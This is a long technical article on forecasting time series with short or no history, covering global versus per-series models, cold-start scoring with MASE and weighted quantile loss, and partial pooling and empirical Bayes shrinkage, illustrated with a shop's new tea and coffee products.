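# Global and per-series forecasting models for time series with little or no history

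## Short series, shared models and how forecasts are scored

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as the weekly sales of a product or the hourly load on a power line. Forecasting methods estimate later values from earlier ones, and most classical methods do this one series at a time. They work badly, or not at all, when a series has little or no history, as with a newly launched product or a newly connected electricity customer. Someone must still order stock or buy power before more data arrives. Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *TMAML*, note that experts have traditionally made such forecasts by judgement and rules of thumb, which becomes impractical as new series keep arriving. The main alternative is to fit one model to many other series and apply it to the new one.

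Suppose a shop sells 500 products and counts its sales once a week. It has three years of records, or 156 weeks, for each of 498 products. A green tea went on sale six weeks ago and sold 12, 15, 11, 14, 18 and 16 packets. A coffee goes on sale tomorrow. The shop orders stock for four weeks at a time, so it wants a forecast for each of the next four weeks. The number of future steps to forecast is called the horizon, $H$, so here $H = 4$. A lag is an earlier value that a model takes as input. A model that predicts next week's sales from this week's and last week's has two lags, or a memory of two.

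### Models for one series

The simplest forecasts have no parameters to estimate. The naive rule repeats the last value, which gives 16 packets of green tea in each of the next four weeks. The historical mean gives 14.3. The seasonal naive rule repeats the value from one season earlier, so the forecast for next January is last January's value or, with daily data, the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, points out that this rule is optimal when each observation equals the one a season before plus random noise. It can't be used for the green tea, which was not on sale a year ago. These rules serve as baselines throughout forecasting research, and they are hard to dismiss on short series, where methods that do estimate parameters can estimate them badly.

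Two classical families of forecasting models are ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) and exponential smoothing. ARIMA first applies a differencing step, which turns a drifting series into a series of changes. It then predicts with a linear combination of past values and past forecast errors, as *Forecasting with Deep Learning* (2024) summarises it. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation, so older observations count for less and less. Extended versions treat trend and season the same way.

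Both are normally per-series, or local, models, whose parameters the forecaster estimates from one series only. The shop would fit 499 separate models, one of them to six numbers, and would have no model for the coffee.

### One model for many series

A global model has one set of parameters, estimated from many series together. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) formally define a local algorithm as one that takes a series $X_i$ and returns a forecasting function $f_i$ for that series, and a global algorithm as one that takes the whole set of series and returns a single function $g$ to forecast all of them.

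A small linear model shows what changes. Let the forecast for next week be

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = c + \phi_1 y_t + \phi_2 y_{t-1}.$$

Each row of training data pairs two consecutive weeks with the week that followed. Six weeks of green tea data yield four rows for estimating three unknown numbers, while an established product yields 154. If the shop stacks the rows of all its products into one table, as *Lag Selection for Univariate Time Series Forecasting using Deep Learning* (2024) describes, it can estimate the same three numbers from 76,696 rows. This assumes that products resemble one another enough for the other 76,692 rows to be informative about tea. The usual intuition, which *ModelRadar* (2025) illustrates with related retail products, is that some series show patterns that have not yet appeared in others.

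The definition does not require a neural network. The model above is an ordinary regression, and Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that a neural network can be either local or global without modification. Global training does allow larger models, because a single series usually supports only a handful of free parameters, whereas a large enough collection of related series can support networks with millions.

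Local and global models also differ in when they are trained, which matters a good deal for new products. Common implementations of local models re-estimate the parameters for every forecast. With a global model, training and forecasting are separate steps, so the shop could train once a month and forecast every day, and the trained model would already be available when the green tea's first sales come in. Januschowski and colleagues report that a recurrent neural network took about an hour to train on a laptop and then about 100 milliseconds per forecast, while a standard exponential smoothing package took about 30 milliseconds to fit and forecast.

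Some designs fall between global and per-series models. *Context Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hybrid by Smyl in which each series has its own exponential smoothing parameters, such as those for seasonality, while all series share one recurrent network. Partial pooling is a similar statistical compromise that sets each series' parameters between its own estimate and the shared one.

### What a model learns from and what it reads

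A forecasting model can be both global and univariate, although people often contrast the two terms. A global model's parameters are estimated from many series together, while a per-series model's are estimated from one series alone. A univariate model forecasts a series using only that series' past, while a multivariate model also uses the past of other series. Januschowski and colleagues call the two distinctions "complementary" and add that a forecaster can estimate a global model while still treating the forecasts for different series as independent.

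Suppose the pooled regression gives $c = 3$, $\phi_1 = 0.5$ and $\phi_2 = 0.3$ (invented values). Next week's forecast for the green tea is then

$$3 + 0.5 \times 16 + 0.3 \times 18 = 16.4 \text{ packets.}$$

The only sales figures in this sum are the tea's own last two weeks. The other products did their work earlier, when they helped to set the three parameters. If sales of the shop's black tea doubled tomorrow, the forecast for the green tea would stay at 16.4 until somebody retrained the model. This is a global model making a univariate forecast. (To reach the second week the shop can feed the 16.4 back in as though it had observed it, which is iterated forecasting.)

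If the model had a fourth term, a coefficient times last week's black tea sales, it would be multivariate, and the doubling of black tea sales would immediately change the green tea forecast. This would not require pooling. The shop could fit the regression to the green tea's weeks alone, though that would be unwise with only six weeks of data.

The literature does not always separate these terms clearly. Montero-Manso and Hyndman call the local approach the "standard univariate" problem and then introduce the global approach as a univariate alternative, which is correct but easy to misread. *Context Neural Networks* uses the term "global (univariate) modeling" to show that a model can be both. *Think Globally, Act Locally* (2019) criticizes the deep models of its time for training on the entire data set but predicting each series only from its own past. That criticism is fair where series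 affect each other, as when two teas compete for the same customers. For a new product, however, it is usually more important to get sensible parameters, which pooling can supply without any multivariate input.

### Degrees of cold start

A series is in a cold start when it has no observations, or too few to estimate its own model. The term covers several situations that call for different methods.

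The coffee has no observations, so ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the naive rules cannot forecast it, and neither can a global model whose only inputs are lags. The shop does know the product's static attributes, which are facts that do not change over time, such as its category. It also knows some future inputs that it can set or look up in advance, such as the planned price and the dates of public holidays. Janssens and colleagues define zero-window forecasting as forecasting from static attributes and known future inputs only. After $k$ windows of length $H$ have been observed, a forecast may also use those observations. With $H = 4$, the green tea has one full window and half of the next.

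The tea's six weeks of data cover less than one season if the season is a year. They give some idea of its level and week-to-week variation, but not of what happens in December. A global model may have learned the December pattern from the other products, but it can use that pattern for the tea only if it accepts such a short input. If the model requires 52 lags, the forecaster has to pad the series or choose a design that allows inputs of varying length.

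A series with one or two seasons of history is easier to forecast, but still difficult. If the tea had gone on sale fourteen months ago, the shop could use the seasonal naive rule, but it would be copying a single year. A good week that June might reflect the weather, a promotion or chance, and the shop cannot tell which from one year of sales.

The number of seasonal cycles in a record also depends on whether the cycle is weekly or yearly. If the shop had counted daily, the tea would have 42 observations. These would cover six complete weekly cycles, enough to show that Saturdays are busy, but less than one yearly cycle.

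Whether a model has been trained on other series from the same collection is a separate question from how long the new series' record is. The coffee is a new series in a known collection, since the model has learned from 498 other products in the same shop, with the same customers and opening hours. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses the term "inductive" for the ability to forecast series absent from the training data, which global models have and local models lack. If the owner opens a second shop in another country and uses the same model there, both the series and the collection are new, and the case for borrowing is weaker. Pretrained models, which their developers fit to large stocks of public and synthetic series before any user's data arrive, are normally used in this situation.

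### MASE and its trouble with short histories

To compare methods across 500 products, a score must not depend on whether a product sells ten packets a week or ten thousand. Percentage errors are one answer, but they break down when sales are zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, which divides the forecast error by the error of a naive rule on the series' own past. AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series*, part of the documentation of an open-source forecasting library, gives a formula for $N$ series that is equivalent to this one:

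$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{a_i}\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_{i,t} - \hat{y}_{i,t}|, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{s=1}^{T-m} |y_{i,s+m} - y_{i,s}|.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the history and $m$ is the length of the season. When $m = 1$, the denominator uses the plain naive rule. Lower scores are better.

For the green tea, with $m = 1$, the weekly changes were 3, 4, 3, 4 and 2 packets, so $a = 16/5 = 3.2$. If sales over the next four weeks are 19, 15, 20 and 22, a forecast of 17, 17, 18 and 18 misses by 2, 2, 2 and 4. The average miss is 2.5, and the MASE is $2.5/3.2 = 0.78$. The naive forecast of 16 for every week misses by 3.5 on average and has a MASE of 1.09. Its score is above 1 because the denominator uses errors one week ahead, while the numerator uses errors up to four weeks ahead. A method with a MASE slightly above 1 may therefore still have beaten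 the naive rule on the same weeks, and checking this requires the naive rule's own score.

The formula fails for the coffee because there are no past changes to average, so $a$ does not exist. The same is true after one observation, since a change takes two. With two observations $a$ exists but rests on a single difference. If the tea were scored after its first two weeks, with sales of 12 and 15 packets and the same average error of 2.5, the denominator would be 3 and the MASE 0.83. If second-week sales had been 13 packets, the MASE would have been 2.5, and if they had been 12, it would have been undefined. The forecast is equally good in all three cases. Because the average gives every product the same weight, a few launches whose sales happen to change little in the first weeks can shift the score of the whole shop.

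The seasonal version needs more history. With weekly data and $m = 52$, the first usable difference is in week 53. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) uses $m = 12$ for monthly data, so the sum in the denominator starts at the thirteenth month. Benchmark code from AutoGluon warns that the seasonal error is undefined for a history that is shorter than one season, has every value missing or has a seasonal error of zero. Recent papers mostly do not assign a value when the score is undefined. *Hopformer* (2026) leaves such scores undefined rather than substituting a small constant for the missing denominator, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) records them separately.

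That is honest, but the coldest series then tend to drop out of the average, so a good MASE on a benchmark may carry no information about products like the coffee. An evaluator who creates an artificial cold start by hiding an established product's past from the model can avoid this problem by using that past to compute $a$.

### Weighted quantile loss

A shop deciding how much to stock needs more than one number per week. It may want the level that sales will stay below with 90% probability, which is the 0.9 quantile of the forecast distribution. The quantile loss scores such a forecast $f$ at level $q$ against the actual value $y$. In the notation of AutoGluon,

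$$\rho_q(y, f) = \begin{cases} 2(1-q)(f-y) & \text{if } y < f,\\ 2q(y-f) & \text{if } y \ge f.\end{cases}$$

If the shop's 0.9 quantile forecast for the tea is 25 packets and it sells 20, the loss is $2 \times 0.1 \times 5 = 1$. If it sells 30, the loss is $2 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 9$. The penalty is larger because sales should exceed the 0.9 quantile only about 10% of the time. At $q = 0.5$, the loss equals the absolute error.

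The weighted quantile loss, WQL, adds these losses over all series and weeks, divides by total actual sales, and averages over a set $Q$ of quantile levels, often 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9:

$$\text{WQL} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\sum_{i,t} \rho_q(y_{i,t}, f^q_{i,t})}{\sum_{i,t} |y_{i,t}|}.$$

The denominator comes from the weeks being forecast, so the score needs no history and works for the coffee. However, large series dominate it. Suppose the black tea sells 1,000 packets over the horizon with a total loss of 100 (averaged over the quantile levels), and the coffee sells 10 with a loss of 8. The pooled WQL is $108/1010 = 0.11$, and the poor coffee forecast barely affects it. Janssens and colleagues compute the ratio for each series and average the ratios, which gives $(0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45$. Their version seems more informative for research on new products, although it is undefined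 for a product that sells nothing over the horizon. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

A distributional score also requires a distributional baseline. Janssens and colleagues take the quantiles of whatever history the new series has and repeat them for every step of the horizon. If the series has no history, they use the quantiles of all the values in the training series. For the coffee, this means forecasting the spread of weekly sales across the shop's other products, which is crude but can be done before the first packet sells.

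## Estimation error in one short series and what pooling does to it

The green tea's six weeks of sales give the shop's two-lag regression four rows of training data for three parameters. Least squares gives $c = 16.7$, $\phi_1 = 0.11$ and $\phi_2 = -0.27$, and a forecast of 13.6 packets for week seven. If the tea had sold 13 packets in week three instead of 11, the same calculation would give $\phi_1 = 0.15$ and $\phi_2 = 0.13$, and a forecast of 16.0. Two extra packets four weeks earlier change the sign of a coefficient and move the forecast by more than two packets. Even if tea sales followed a two-lag rule exactly, the shop would still forecast badly, because four rows are too few to estimate the parameters well.

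### Parameters against observations

Suppose the regression is correct, its noise has variance $s^2$, and the forecaster estimates $K$ parameters from $n$ rows. Estimation then adds roughly $s^2K/n$ to the expected squared error of a forecast, averaged over inputs like those in the training rows. This is three quarters of the noise variance for the tea and about 2% of it for an established product with 154 rows.

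Adding a relevant input can therefore make forecasts worse. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2017), in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models*, forecast the annual revenues of several hundred US bank holding companies, as a percentage of assets, from short histories. With five years of data and a separately estimated intercept for each bank, the mean squared error was 0.79. When they also estimated each bank's own response to the unemployment rate, the error rose to 2.52. Unemployment plausibly affects bank revenues, but five annual figures are too few to estimate the size of the effect for one bank. In a regression with the same coefficients for all banks, adding unemployment barely changed the error, from 0.71 to 0.72.

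The number of observations a model needs depends on the noise in the series and the number of parameters. *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, therefore finds no justification for the common rule that ARIMA needs 30 observations. The post notes that least squares needs more observations than parameters, while methods that penalise large coefficients, such as the lasso, can work with fewer, but being able to fit a model does not guarantee a useful forecast.

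### Choosing the order from the same data

The calculation above took the two lags as given. In practice the forecaster must also choose the model's order, meaning how many lags, differences and past errors it uses. Software often does this with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes each parameter. On short series the penalty usually outweighs the improvement in fit from adding parameters. Hyndsight reports the results of an automatic ARIMA procedure on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, an early public forecasting contest. The procedure selected no parameters for 32 series, one for 95, two for 15 and three for 2. A later run, reported in the textbook section *Forecasting very short time series*, gave 54, 73, 15 and 2. In both runs, 127 of the 144 series got models with at most one parameter. Many of these models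 were random walks, which produce the naive forecast.

That caution is sensible, but selection also adds error. In large samples, the AIC includes a candidate term whose true coefficient is zero about 16% of the time. Those are the samples in which chance has pushed the estimate furthest from zero, so they account for about 57% of the squared error from always including the term. With four independent irrelevant candidates, the chance of including at least one is about 50%.

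Short series often lead to errors about seasonality. *Know your time series*, a forecasting textbook chapter, warns that with too little data, the risk of finding seasonality that does not exist is much higher than the risk of missing real seasonality. Automatic procedures can also miss real seasonality, and a later section describes a simulation in which they do so after two cycles of data.

### Why short series look less persistent than they are

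Least squares also errs in a predictable direction when the inputs are lags. Consider a series that drifts back towards its mean $\mu$:

$$y_t - \mu = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The estimate of $\phi$ from a short record is too low on average. With $T$ observations, the bias is approximately $-(1+3\phi)/T$ (Kendall, 1954; Marriott and Pope, 1954). If $\phi = 0.5$, the average estimate is about 0.25 with ten observations and 0.475 with a hundred.

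The bias arises because the forecaster has to estimate the mean from the same few weeks. Deviations from a sample average sum to zero, so some weeks must lie above it and others below, even if sales stayed above the true mean throughout. The record then seems to return to its mean faster than the series does. With two observations, the deviations are always equal and opposite, which looks like a reversal whatever $\phi$ is. If $\phi = 0.5$ and the tea sells 8 packets above its mean one week, the shop should expect sales 4 above the mean the next week, but with an estimate of 0.25 it would expect 2.

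Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, also treat this bias as proportional to $1/T$, and estimate it with the half-jackknife. They fit the model to the whole record and to each half. The estimate from each half has about twice the bias of the full estimate, so doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the two half estimates removes most of the bias. Each half must be long enough to fit the model, and the tea's record is too short for that.

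Pooling does not always remove bias from estimates of persistence. If a global model estimates a separate mean for every series, each short series contributes the same downward bias, and averaging over a thousand of them does not remove it. If the model instead imposes one mean on all series, it tends to overestimate persistence, because a product that always sells more than the others looks persistent. Liu and colleagues avoid both problems with estimators designed for many short series.

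### Minimum lengths for seasonal models

Seasonal models need many observations because they have many parameters. Exponential smoothing with a trend and monthly seasonality has 16 parameters (three smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting trend and eleven free seasonal values), so it needs at least 17 months of data. The quarterly version has eight parameters and needs nine quarters. *Know your time series* gives the same two minimums, which it takes from Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*. By the same count, weekly data with a yearly season would need 57 weeks. A tea with fourteen months of sales would meet that minimum, although its data would cover most weeks of the year only once.

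Hyndman and Kostenko stress that the minimum sample size may not be enough to estimate seasonality well. How much more data is needed depends on the noise, and they consider published tables of sample sizes too simple. Describing the yearly pattern with a few sine and cosine waves reduces the requirement. A single pair uses two parameters, compared with 51 for separate weekly effects, but it can represent only a smooth rise and fall.

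de Alba and Mendoza, in *Bayesian Forecasting Methods for Short Time Series*, show how much a simpler model can gain. They forecast the 1978 total of monthly electricity use in Iowa City, updating the forecast after each month of that year. Their Bayesian model assumes that each part of the year contributes a stable share of the annual total, so if 40% of electricity use normally falls by May, dividing use to date by 0.4 gives a forecast for the year. With two earlier years of data, its average error was 1.03%, against 7.98% for ARIMA. The ARIMA forecasts swung from 4,928 in May to 7,275 in July, while the actual total was 6,118. With seven earlier years the order reversed, with errors of 0.53% for ARIMA and 1.16% for the Bayesian model.

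The exact ratios mean little because they come from one series and one test year, but the reversal is expected. The Bayesian model had a deliberately uninformative prior and used no data from other cities. It was more accurate than ARIMA with two years of data because it had fewer parameters to estimate. With seven years, ARIMA had enough data to estimate the serial dependence that the Bayesian model ignored, and it became the more accurate of the two.

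### Pooling as a trade of variance for bias

Data from other series can also reduce estimation error. The simplest case has one parameter per series, its mean. Let product $i$ have true mean weekly sales $\theta_i$, and let these means vary across products around a common mean $\mu$ with variance $t^2$. Each week's sales equal $\theta_i$ plus independent noise with variance $s^2$. A new product has $n$ weeks of sales with average $\bar{y}$.

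If the shop uses the product's own average as its estimate, the expected squared estimation error is $s^2/n$. The estimate is unbiased, but it varies a lot when $n$ is small.

If the shop has many products and uses the average of them all, its estimate is effectively $\mu$. This estimate hardly varies, but it is off by the difference between this product and the typical one. The square of that error, averaged over products, is $t^2$, however many weeks of sales the shop collects.

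A mixture $w\bar{y} + (1-w)\mu$ combines the two errors. They are independent, so its expected squared error is

$$w^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\,t^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n},$$

and substituting this back gives the smallest achievable error,

$$\frac{t^2 \cdot s^2/n}{t^2 + s^2/n} = \frac{1}{1/t^2 + n/s^2}.$$

This mixture is called partial pooling. Its two sources of information have precisions $1/t^2$ and $n/s^2$, and the precision of the mixture is their sum. If $s^2 = 9$ and $t^2 = 1$, weekly sales vary by about three packets around a product's mean, and the means differ by about one packet.

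| Weeks of sales ($n$) | Own mean | Pooled mean | Best mixture | Weight on own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A product's own mean and the pooled mean are equally accurate when $s^2/n = t^2$, or $n = s^2/t^2$, which is nine weeks here. With fewer weeks of sales, the pooled mean alone is more accurate than the product's own mean alone. The pooled mean is therefore about as informative as nine weeks of the product's own sales. If the tea averages 14.3 packets over six weeks and the pooled mean is 16 (an invented value), the best mixture gives the tea's own mean a weight of 0.4 and forecasts 15.3 packets. The coffee has $n = 0$, so its own sales get zero weight and its forecast is the pooled mean.

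At the crossover, $n = 9$, averaging the series' own mean $\bar{y}$ and the pooled mean $\mu$ halves the expected error. If the means and the noise are normally distributed, this average is the best estimate. Any rule that picks one of the two, such as a significance test or the AIC, is then equally far from the best estimate whichever it picks, so its expected error is 1, the same as always using $\bar{y}$ or always using $\mu$.

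The crossover depends on the parameter being estimated. Products may sell ten packets a week or ten thousand, so $t^2$ for the level can be very large, and one week of a product's own sales may be better evidence of its level than the sales of all other products together. The effect of the week before Christmas can be observed only once a year in each series, so if the same variances applied, a product's own estimate would need nine years of data to match the pooled one. A sensible model therefore takes the level mostly from the new series and the seasonal pattern mostly from the others.

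The gains in the table are also larger than a shop would see in its forecasts. Next week's sales contain noise that no estimate of the mean can remove, which adds $s^2 = 9$ to every entry. At $n = 3$ the squared forecast errors are 12 for the own mean, 10 for the pooled mean and 9.75 for the mixture. Replacing the own mean with the mixture cuts the estimation error by three quarters, from 3 to 0.75, but the forecast error by only 19%. The typical miss falls from about 3.5 packets to 3.1. Experiments on noisy series can therefore show only small differences in forecast error between methods whose estimation errors differ greatly.

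### Estimating how much to share

The formula requires $t^2$ and $s^2$, which the shop can estimate from the collection. Across products with three weeks of sales each, the observed averages have variance $t^2 + s^2/n = 4$. Noise accounts for 3 of that 4, so each average should move three quarters of the way towards the common mean.

This is essentially the estimator that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. For $N$ series of equal length and known noise variance, the version that shrinks towards the overall average $\bar{\bar{y}}$ is

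$$\hat{\theta}_i = \bar{\bar{y}} + \left(1 - \frac{(N-3)\,s^2/n}{\sum_j (\bar{y}_j - \bar{\bar{y}})^2}\right)(\bar{y}_i - \bar{\bar{y}}).$$

With four or more series and normal noise, the estimator has lower total expected squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true means are, even if they do not come from a common population. If the means are far apart, the sum in the denominator is large and the estimator hardly shrinks the averages.

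The guarantee applies to the total error over all the series, so pooling can make the estimate for an unusual product worse even when it reduces the total. At $n = 3$ in the example, the best mixture does worse than the product's own average if the product's true mean is more than about 2.2 packets from the common mean, as it is for 2.5% of products under a normal distribution. The guarantee also covers only series that have observations, so a forecast for the coffee needs the further assumption that the coffee resembles the products already on record.

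Estimating the population from the collection and then using the estimates as a prior is called empirical Bayes. A hierarchical Bayesian model also places probability distributions on $\mu$, $t^2$ and $s^2$, so that uncertainty about how much the products differ carries over into the forecasts. This matters most when there are few series. Five products provide little information about $t^2$, so the prior on it affects how far the forecasts shrink. The choice of prior may matter even with larger collections, since Pesaran and colleagues found in simulations that their hierarchical forecasts were highly sensitive to the priors.

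The population need not be normal either. Liu and colleagues use Tweedie's formula, which adds a correction to each series' own estimate $\hat{\theta}_i$:

$$\mathrm{E}[\theta_i \mid \hat{\theta}_i] = \hat{\theta}_i + v\,\frac{d}{d\hat{\theta}_i}\ln p(\hat{\theta}_i).$$

Here $v$ is the noise variance of the estimate and $p$ is the density of such estimates across all series. The correction moves an estimate towards values that are more common in the collection. If $p$ is normal, the correction gives the mixture derived above. The forecaster can estimate $p$ directly from the observed estimates, without first working out the distribution of the true means.

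### Results on panel data

Economists have studied this trade-off in panels, which are collections of series observed over the same periods, using models with more than one parameter. Pesaran and colleagues show that forecasts from individual estimates have an average squared error equal to the noise plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. For pooled forecasts, the added term depends on how much the parameters differ across series, and it does not vanish as the data grow. The two added terms correspond to $s^2/n$ and $t^2$. Pesaran and colleagues also give an optimal weight for each series, which reduces to the $w$ above when the mean is the only parameter.

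The simulations used 100 series, each following a model with one lag and one outside predictor. The table below gives squared forecast error as a ratio to that of individual estimation, so values below 1 mean that sharing reduced the error. In these runs, the predictors were one standard deviation from their means. Low heterogeneity means that only the intercepts differed across series, and high heterogeneity means that all coefficients did.

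| Method | Heterogeneity | $T = 20$ | $T = 50$ | $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | low | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Empirical Bayes | low | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pooled | high | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| Empirical Bayes | high | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Full pooling was clearly the best method only with 20 observations and similar series. Empirical Bayes never did worse than individual estimation on average, but most of its advantage was gone by $T = 50$. When the predictors were at their means, pooling cut the error by 18% at $T = 20$ even under high heterogeneity, because differences in slopes have little effect there.

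Liu and colleagues simulated much shorter histories, with 1,000 series of three periods each. The intercepts and the noise both had variance 1, and all series shared a lag coefficient of 0.5. They measured how much each method's error exceeded that of an ideal forecaster who knows the shared parameters and the distribution of intercepts but not any individual series' intercept. They then divided this excess by the ideal forecaster's unavoidable uncertainty about the intercept. The result was 0.005 for their best empirical Bayes forecast, 0.36 for separately estimated intercepts and 0.66 for one pooled regression.

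The simple formulas account for most of this. With $s^2 = t^2 = 1$, the crossover is at one observation, so after three observations a series' own estimate should beat the pooled one. Its error should be $1/3$, against $1/4$ for the best mixture. That is an excess of 0.33, close to the 0.36 in the simulation. The pooled mean should have an excess of 3, far above the pooled regression's 0.66. The regression does better because it uses each series' last value, which carries information about that series' level. A global model that uses lags as inputs can therefore adapt somewhat to a new series without estimating any parameters for it.

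In the same simulation, forecasts from separately estimated intercepts were too high for the 5% of series with the highest latest values. The median error was 0.56, more than half a standard deviation of the noise, compared with close to zero for the best empirical Bayes forecast. A shop that reorders heavily after a product's three best weeks overestimates demand in the same way, since part of a strong start is usually luck.

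The results on real data favour sharing in both studies, but they differ on how much individual adjustment adds. Pesaran and colleagues forecast house price growth one quarter ahead in 362 US metropolitan areas, using the latest 60 quarters for estimation. Pooling lowered the average squared error by 8% and beat individual estimation in 61% of areas, while empirical Bayes lowered it by 10% and beat individual estimation in 94%. They also forecast 187 components of US consumer price inflation from 60 months of data. Pooling cut the average error by 12% but beat individual estimation on only 44% of these series, and it was the worst of the eight methods on 40%. Empirical Bayes cut the average error by 11%, beat individual estimation on 98% of the series and was never the worst method. A manager responsible for every series would probably prefer empirical Bayes, despite its slightly smaller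 average gain.

For the banks, Liu and colleagues found little to gain beyond full pooling. With three years of data, the mean squared errors were 0.71 for the pooled regression, 0.74 for empirical Bayes and 0.90 for separate intercepts. With eleven years, they were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.48. After accounting for each bank's initial revenue, the estimated differences between intercepts were practically zero in the samples ending between 2007 and 2010. Those samples were close to the case $t^2 = 0$, in which an individual adjustment mostly adds noise.

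### Whether the new series belongs to the same population

All of these calculations assume that the new product's mean comes from the same distribution as the old products' means. Liu and colleagues formally state the corresponding assumption for their panel, that the unit-specific coefficients are independent and identically distributed across units. This assumption is doubtful for a shop's products because the shop chooses what to launch, often to fill a gap in its range.

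Suppose the common mean is 16 packets and the shop starts selling canned iced coffee, its first cold drink, with a true mean of 22. Before any sales, the pooled mean has a squared error of 36, compared with the 1 given by the formula. After three weeks, the mixture's expected squared error is 20.4, against 3 for the product's own average. After 36 weeks, the mixture's error is still 1.6, against 0.25. The weight is optimal for a typical product, but it keeps this product's estimate too close to the common mean for most of a year.

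Early sales let the shop check the premise. If it held, a three-week average would vary around 16 with variance $t^2 + s^2/n = 4$, a standard deviation of 2. An average of 22 would be three standard deviations away, and the shop should shrink it less. A single week at 22 would be only 1.9 standard deviations away, which is weak evidence against the premise. With no sales, the shop can't make this check, so its forecast for the coffee depends entirely on its judgement of what the coffee resembles.

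*Know your time series* distinguishes semi-new products, such as a new flavour in an existing category, from products unlike anything the firm has sold. It suggests starting from the trend and seasonality of the predecessor or category for semi-new products. It recommends market research and a model of the product's life cycle for truly novel ones, because the usual time series methods "do not hold". Some products are hard to place in either group. *Determining analogies based on the integration of multiple information sources* describes grouping analogous series as the first modelling step, and one that has received limited research. It argues for grouping series by both their observed patterns and the variables that drive them, but only the drivers are available for a product without sales.

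A collection can also contain several populations. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues drew the intercepts from a distribution with two peaks. Shrinking under the assumption of a single normal population gave an excess error of 1.03, hardly better than the 1.07 for separate estimates, because it pulled the estimated intercepts towards a centre where few of the true ones lay. Estimating the shape of the distribution from the data reduced the excess to 0.30. When the population was almost normal, this flexible method did worse than the normal one, at 0.18 against 0.05. Estimating the shape adds error of its own, and it can't reveal a kind of product that the collection has never included.

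Survivorship is harder to notice, since the old products may look comparable. The shop's 498 established products all have three years of sales because nobody withdrew them. Suppose products' true means at launch average 16 with variance 1, and the shop eventually drops every product whose mean is below 16. The survivors average 16.8, with a variance of only 0.36. A forecaster who learns from them makes initial forecasts for new products that are too high and underestimates how much those products differ, which moves the apparent crossover from 9 weeks to 25.

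For a new launch with no sales yet, the pooled forecast then has an expected estimation error of 1.64, compared with 1 if it used the full launch population. After three weeks, the mixture's error is 1.34, well below the 3 of the product's own average. After nine weeks, the mixture is only slightly better, at 0.95 compared with 1. After 36 weeks, pooling makes the forecast worse, with an error of 0.36 compared with 0.25 for the product's own average.

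The panel studies have a version of this problem. Liu and colleagues removed outliers and required a complete record over each sample, so their eleven-year sample could include only banks with thirteen consecutive years of data. Banks often merge, which can cut a record short. Pesaran and colleagues left out price series with gaps in the estimation window. These choices are reasonable for studying estimation, but they mean the measured gains apply to series that lasted and, in the bank study, were not outliers.

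A shop can reduce the problem by keeping the records of withdrawn products and learning from the first weeks of every launch. That also avoids comparing a new product with others in their third year, when early curiosity has worn off and regular customers have found them. The shop still has to check whether its sales records reflect demand. As *Know your time series* points out, sales fall short of demand whenever stock runs out, so a launch that sold out in its second week can look like a failure in the data.

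## Whether the series must be alike for a shared model to work

Partial pooling helps when products resemble one another, but it can make forecasts worse for a product that differs from the rest, as the canned iced coffee showed. Montero-Manso and Hyndman argue that a global model can work without that resemblance. They show that one function can reproduce whatever forecasts a collection of per-series models makes, and that fitting one function to many series carries less risk of overfitting (mistaking noise in the training data for a pattern) than fitting one to each. They conclude that a global model can use many more lags than a per-series model, and that it needs them. The argument works well for later values of the series that the model trained on, but a new series violates several of its conditions.

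### One function for unlike series

A per-series method applies the function it estimates from a series $X$ to that same $X$. The forecast depends on nothing but $X$, so two identical series always get identical forecasts. The whole procedure, estimation included, is therefore one function of its input:

$$g(X) = \big(A_L(X)\big)(X),$$

where $A_L$ is the local algorithm. A shop could apply this $g$ to tea and a power company could apply it to hourly load, without assuming that the two behave alike.

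The published proof uses a finite set of series. A table that lists each series beside its per-series forecast defines a function, and a sufficiently flexible polynomial or neural network can reproduce it. Conversely, a local algorithm can return the same function whatever data it receives. The two approaches can therefore produce the same sets of forecasts, however much the series differ.

A shared model can work for unlike series only because each series' own past is an input. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of forecasting ice cream sales and umbrella sales from temperature alone. A single function must return the same forecast for both products on a 30-degree day, which is wrong for at least one of them. If each product's past sales are also an input, the function can return a different forecast for each.

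The equivalence can also fail if the function uses only the last few values. The pooled two-lag regression forecasts 16.4 packets for any product that sold 18 and then 16. The green tea did, but so might a hot chocolate that sold 40, 34, 29, 23, 18 and 16 packets as spring arrived. Separate models could forecast a further fall for the chocolate but not for the tea. The shared regression has to give both the same forecast with two lags, but could give them different forecasts with six. A global model may need a longer memory than the per-series models it replaces, because it can only distinguish between kinds of series if their inputs differ.

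The result is about which forecasts are possible. A function that matches the table for 498 products may return anything for the 499th, and the proof gives no method for finding a good function.

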